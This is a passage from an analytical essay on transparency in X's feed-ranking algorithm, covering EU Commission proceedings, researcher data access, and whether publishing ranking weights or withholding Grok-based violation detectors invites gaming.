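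In principle, an approved researcher might use these powers to obtain data that outside experiments lack, such as the predicted reactions and final scores for a sample of feeds, and calculate the effective weights directly. But the researcher has to show that the data is necessary for studying such a risk, and the platform can ask for changes to the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem. Annual audits are also a limited check, because an auditor can conclude that a platform has described its main parameters adequately without judging whether the weights are good for users.

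The Commission began formal proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, it asked for internal documents about the recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents about future changes. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data. The fine didn't concern the feed's ranking. In January 2026, the Commission widened its investigation of the recommender to include the switch to a Grok-based system.

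The failure over public data also matters here because researchers need such data to study a feed independently. Milli and colleagues collected their chronological tweets through an official Twitter interface, and a similar study would be harder to run without that access.

### Disclosure and gaming

The usual argument for secrecy is that people will exploit whatever a platform reveals, and some do try. *x-algo* (2026), a project based on the May code, offers a "growth toolkit" that scores and rewrites posts. Two weeks after the August release, Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) explained to musicians how native video, reply loops and link penalties affect their promotion.

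People share this kind of advice even when the weights are secret. X withheld its weights in January, but Engadget still found users sharing supposed secrets of the new algorithm. One post, viewed more than 350,000 times, promised that X would reward people who "raise the vibrations". Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from the code. People who want to game a feed will act on rumours if they have nothing better. Kleinberg and Raghavan's objection that secrecy favours insiders also applies here.

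A published weight is also harder to exploit than it looks, because it applies to predictions of what viewers will do. According to Antipov's headline, copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like, so a musician might ask ten friends to copy the link to a new song. This helps only if it raises the predicted chance that other viewers will copy the link too. A large coordinated campaign might manage that, and its organisers would know from the published weights which reaction to target.

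A spammer with a copy of a system that detects rule-breaking could test hundreds of versions of a message in private and post only those that pass. X gives a similar reason for withholding the Grok systems that predict violations, and it is a good one. But these predictions can limit who sees a post, so outsiders checking for unfair suppression would want to examine them. Confidential access for auditors and approved researchers would suit these systems better than either publication or complete secrecy.

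The case for hiding ordinary weights is weaker. X said in January that it was withholding them for security, then published them seven months later. Competitors may also gain little from the exact values. Roberg points out that a large rival can run tests on its own users, so it would learn more from the list of things X adjusts, which X had already published in May.

X could measure whether publishing the weights makes a feed worse. If people start copying links much more often, but those who see the posts are no more likely to follow the author or come back, copying a link has probably become a less faithful sign of value and should get a lower weight. X has the data from before and after 13 August 2026 to make this comparison, and outsiders would need the same data to check its answer.
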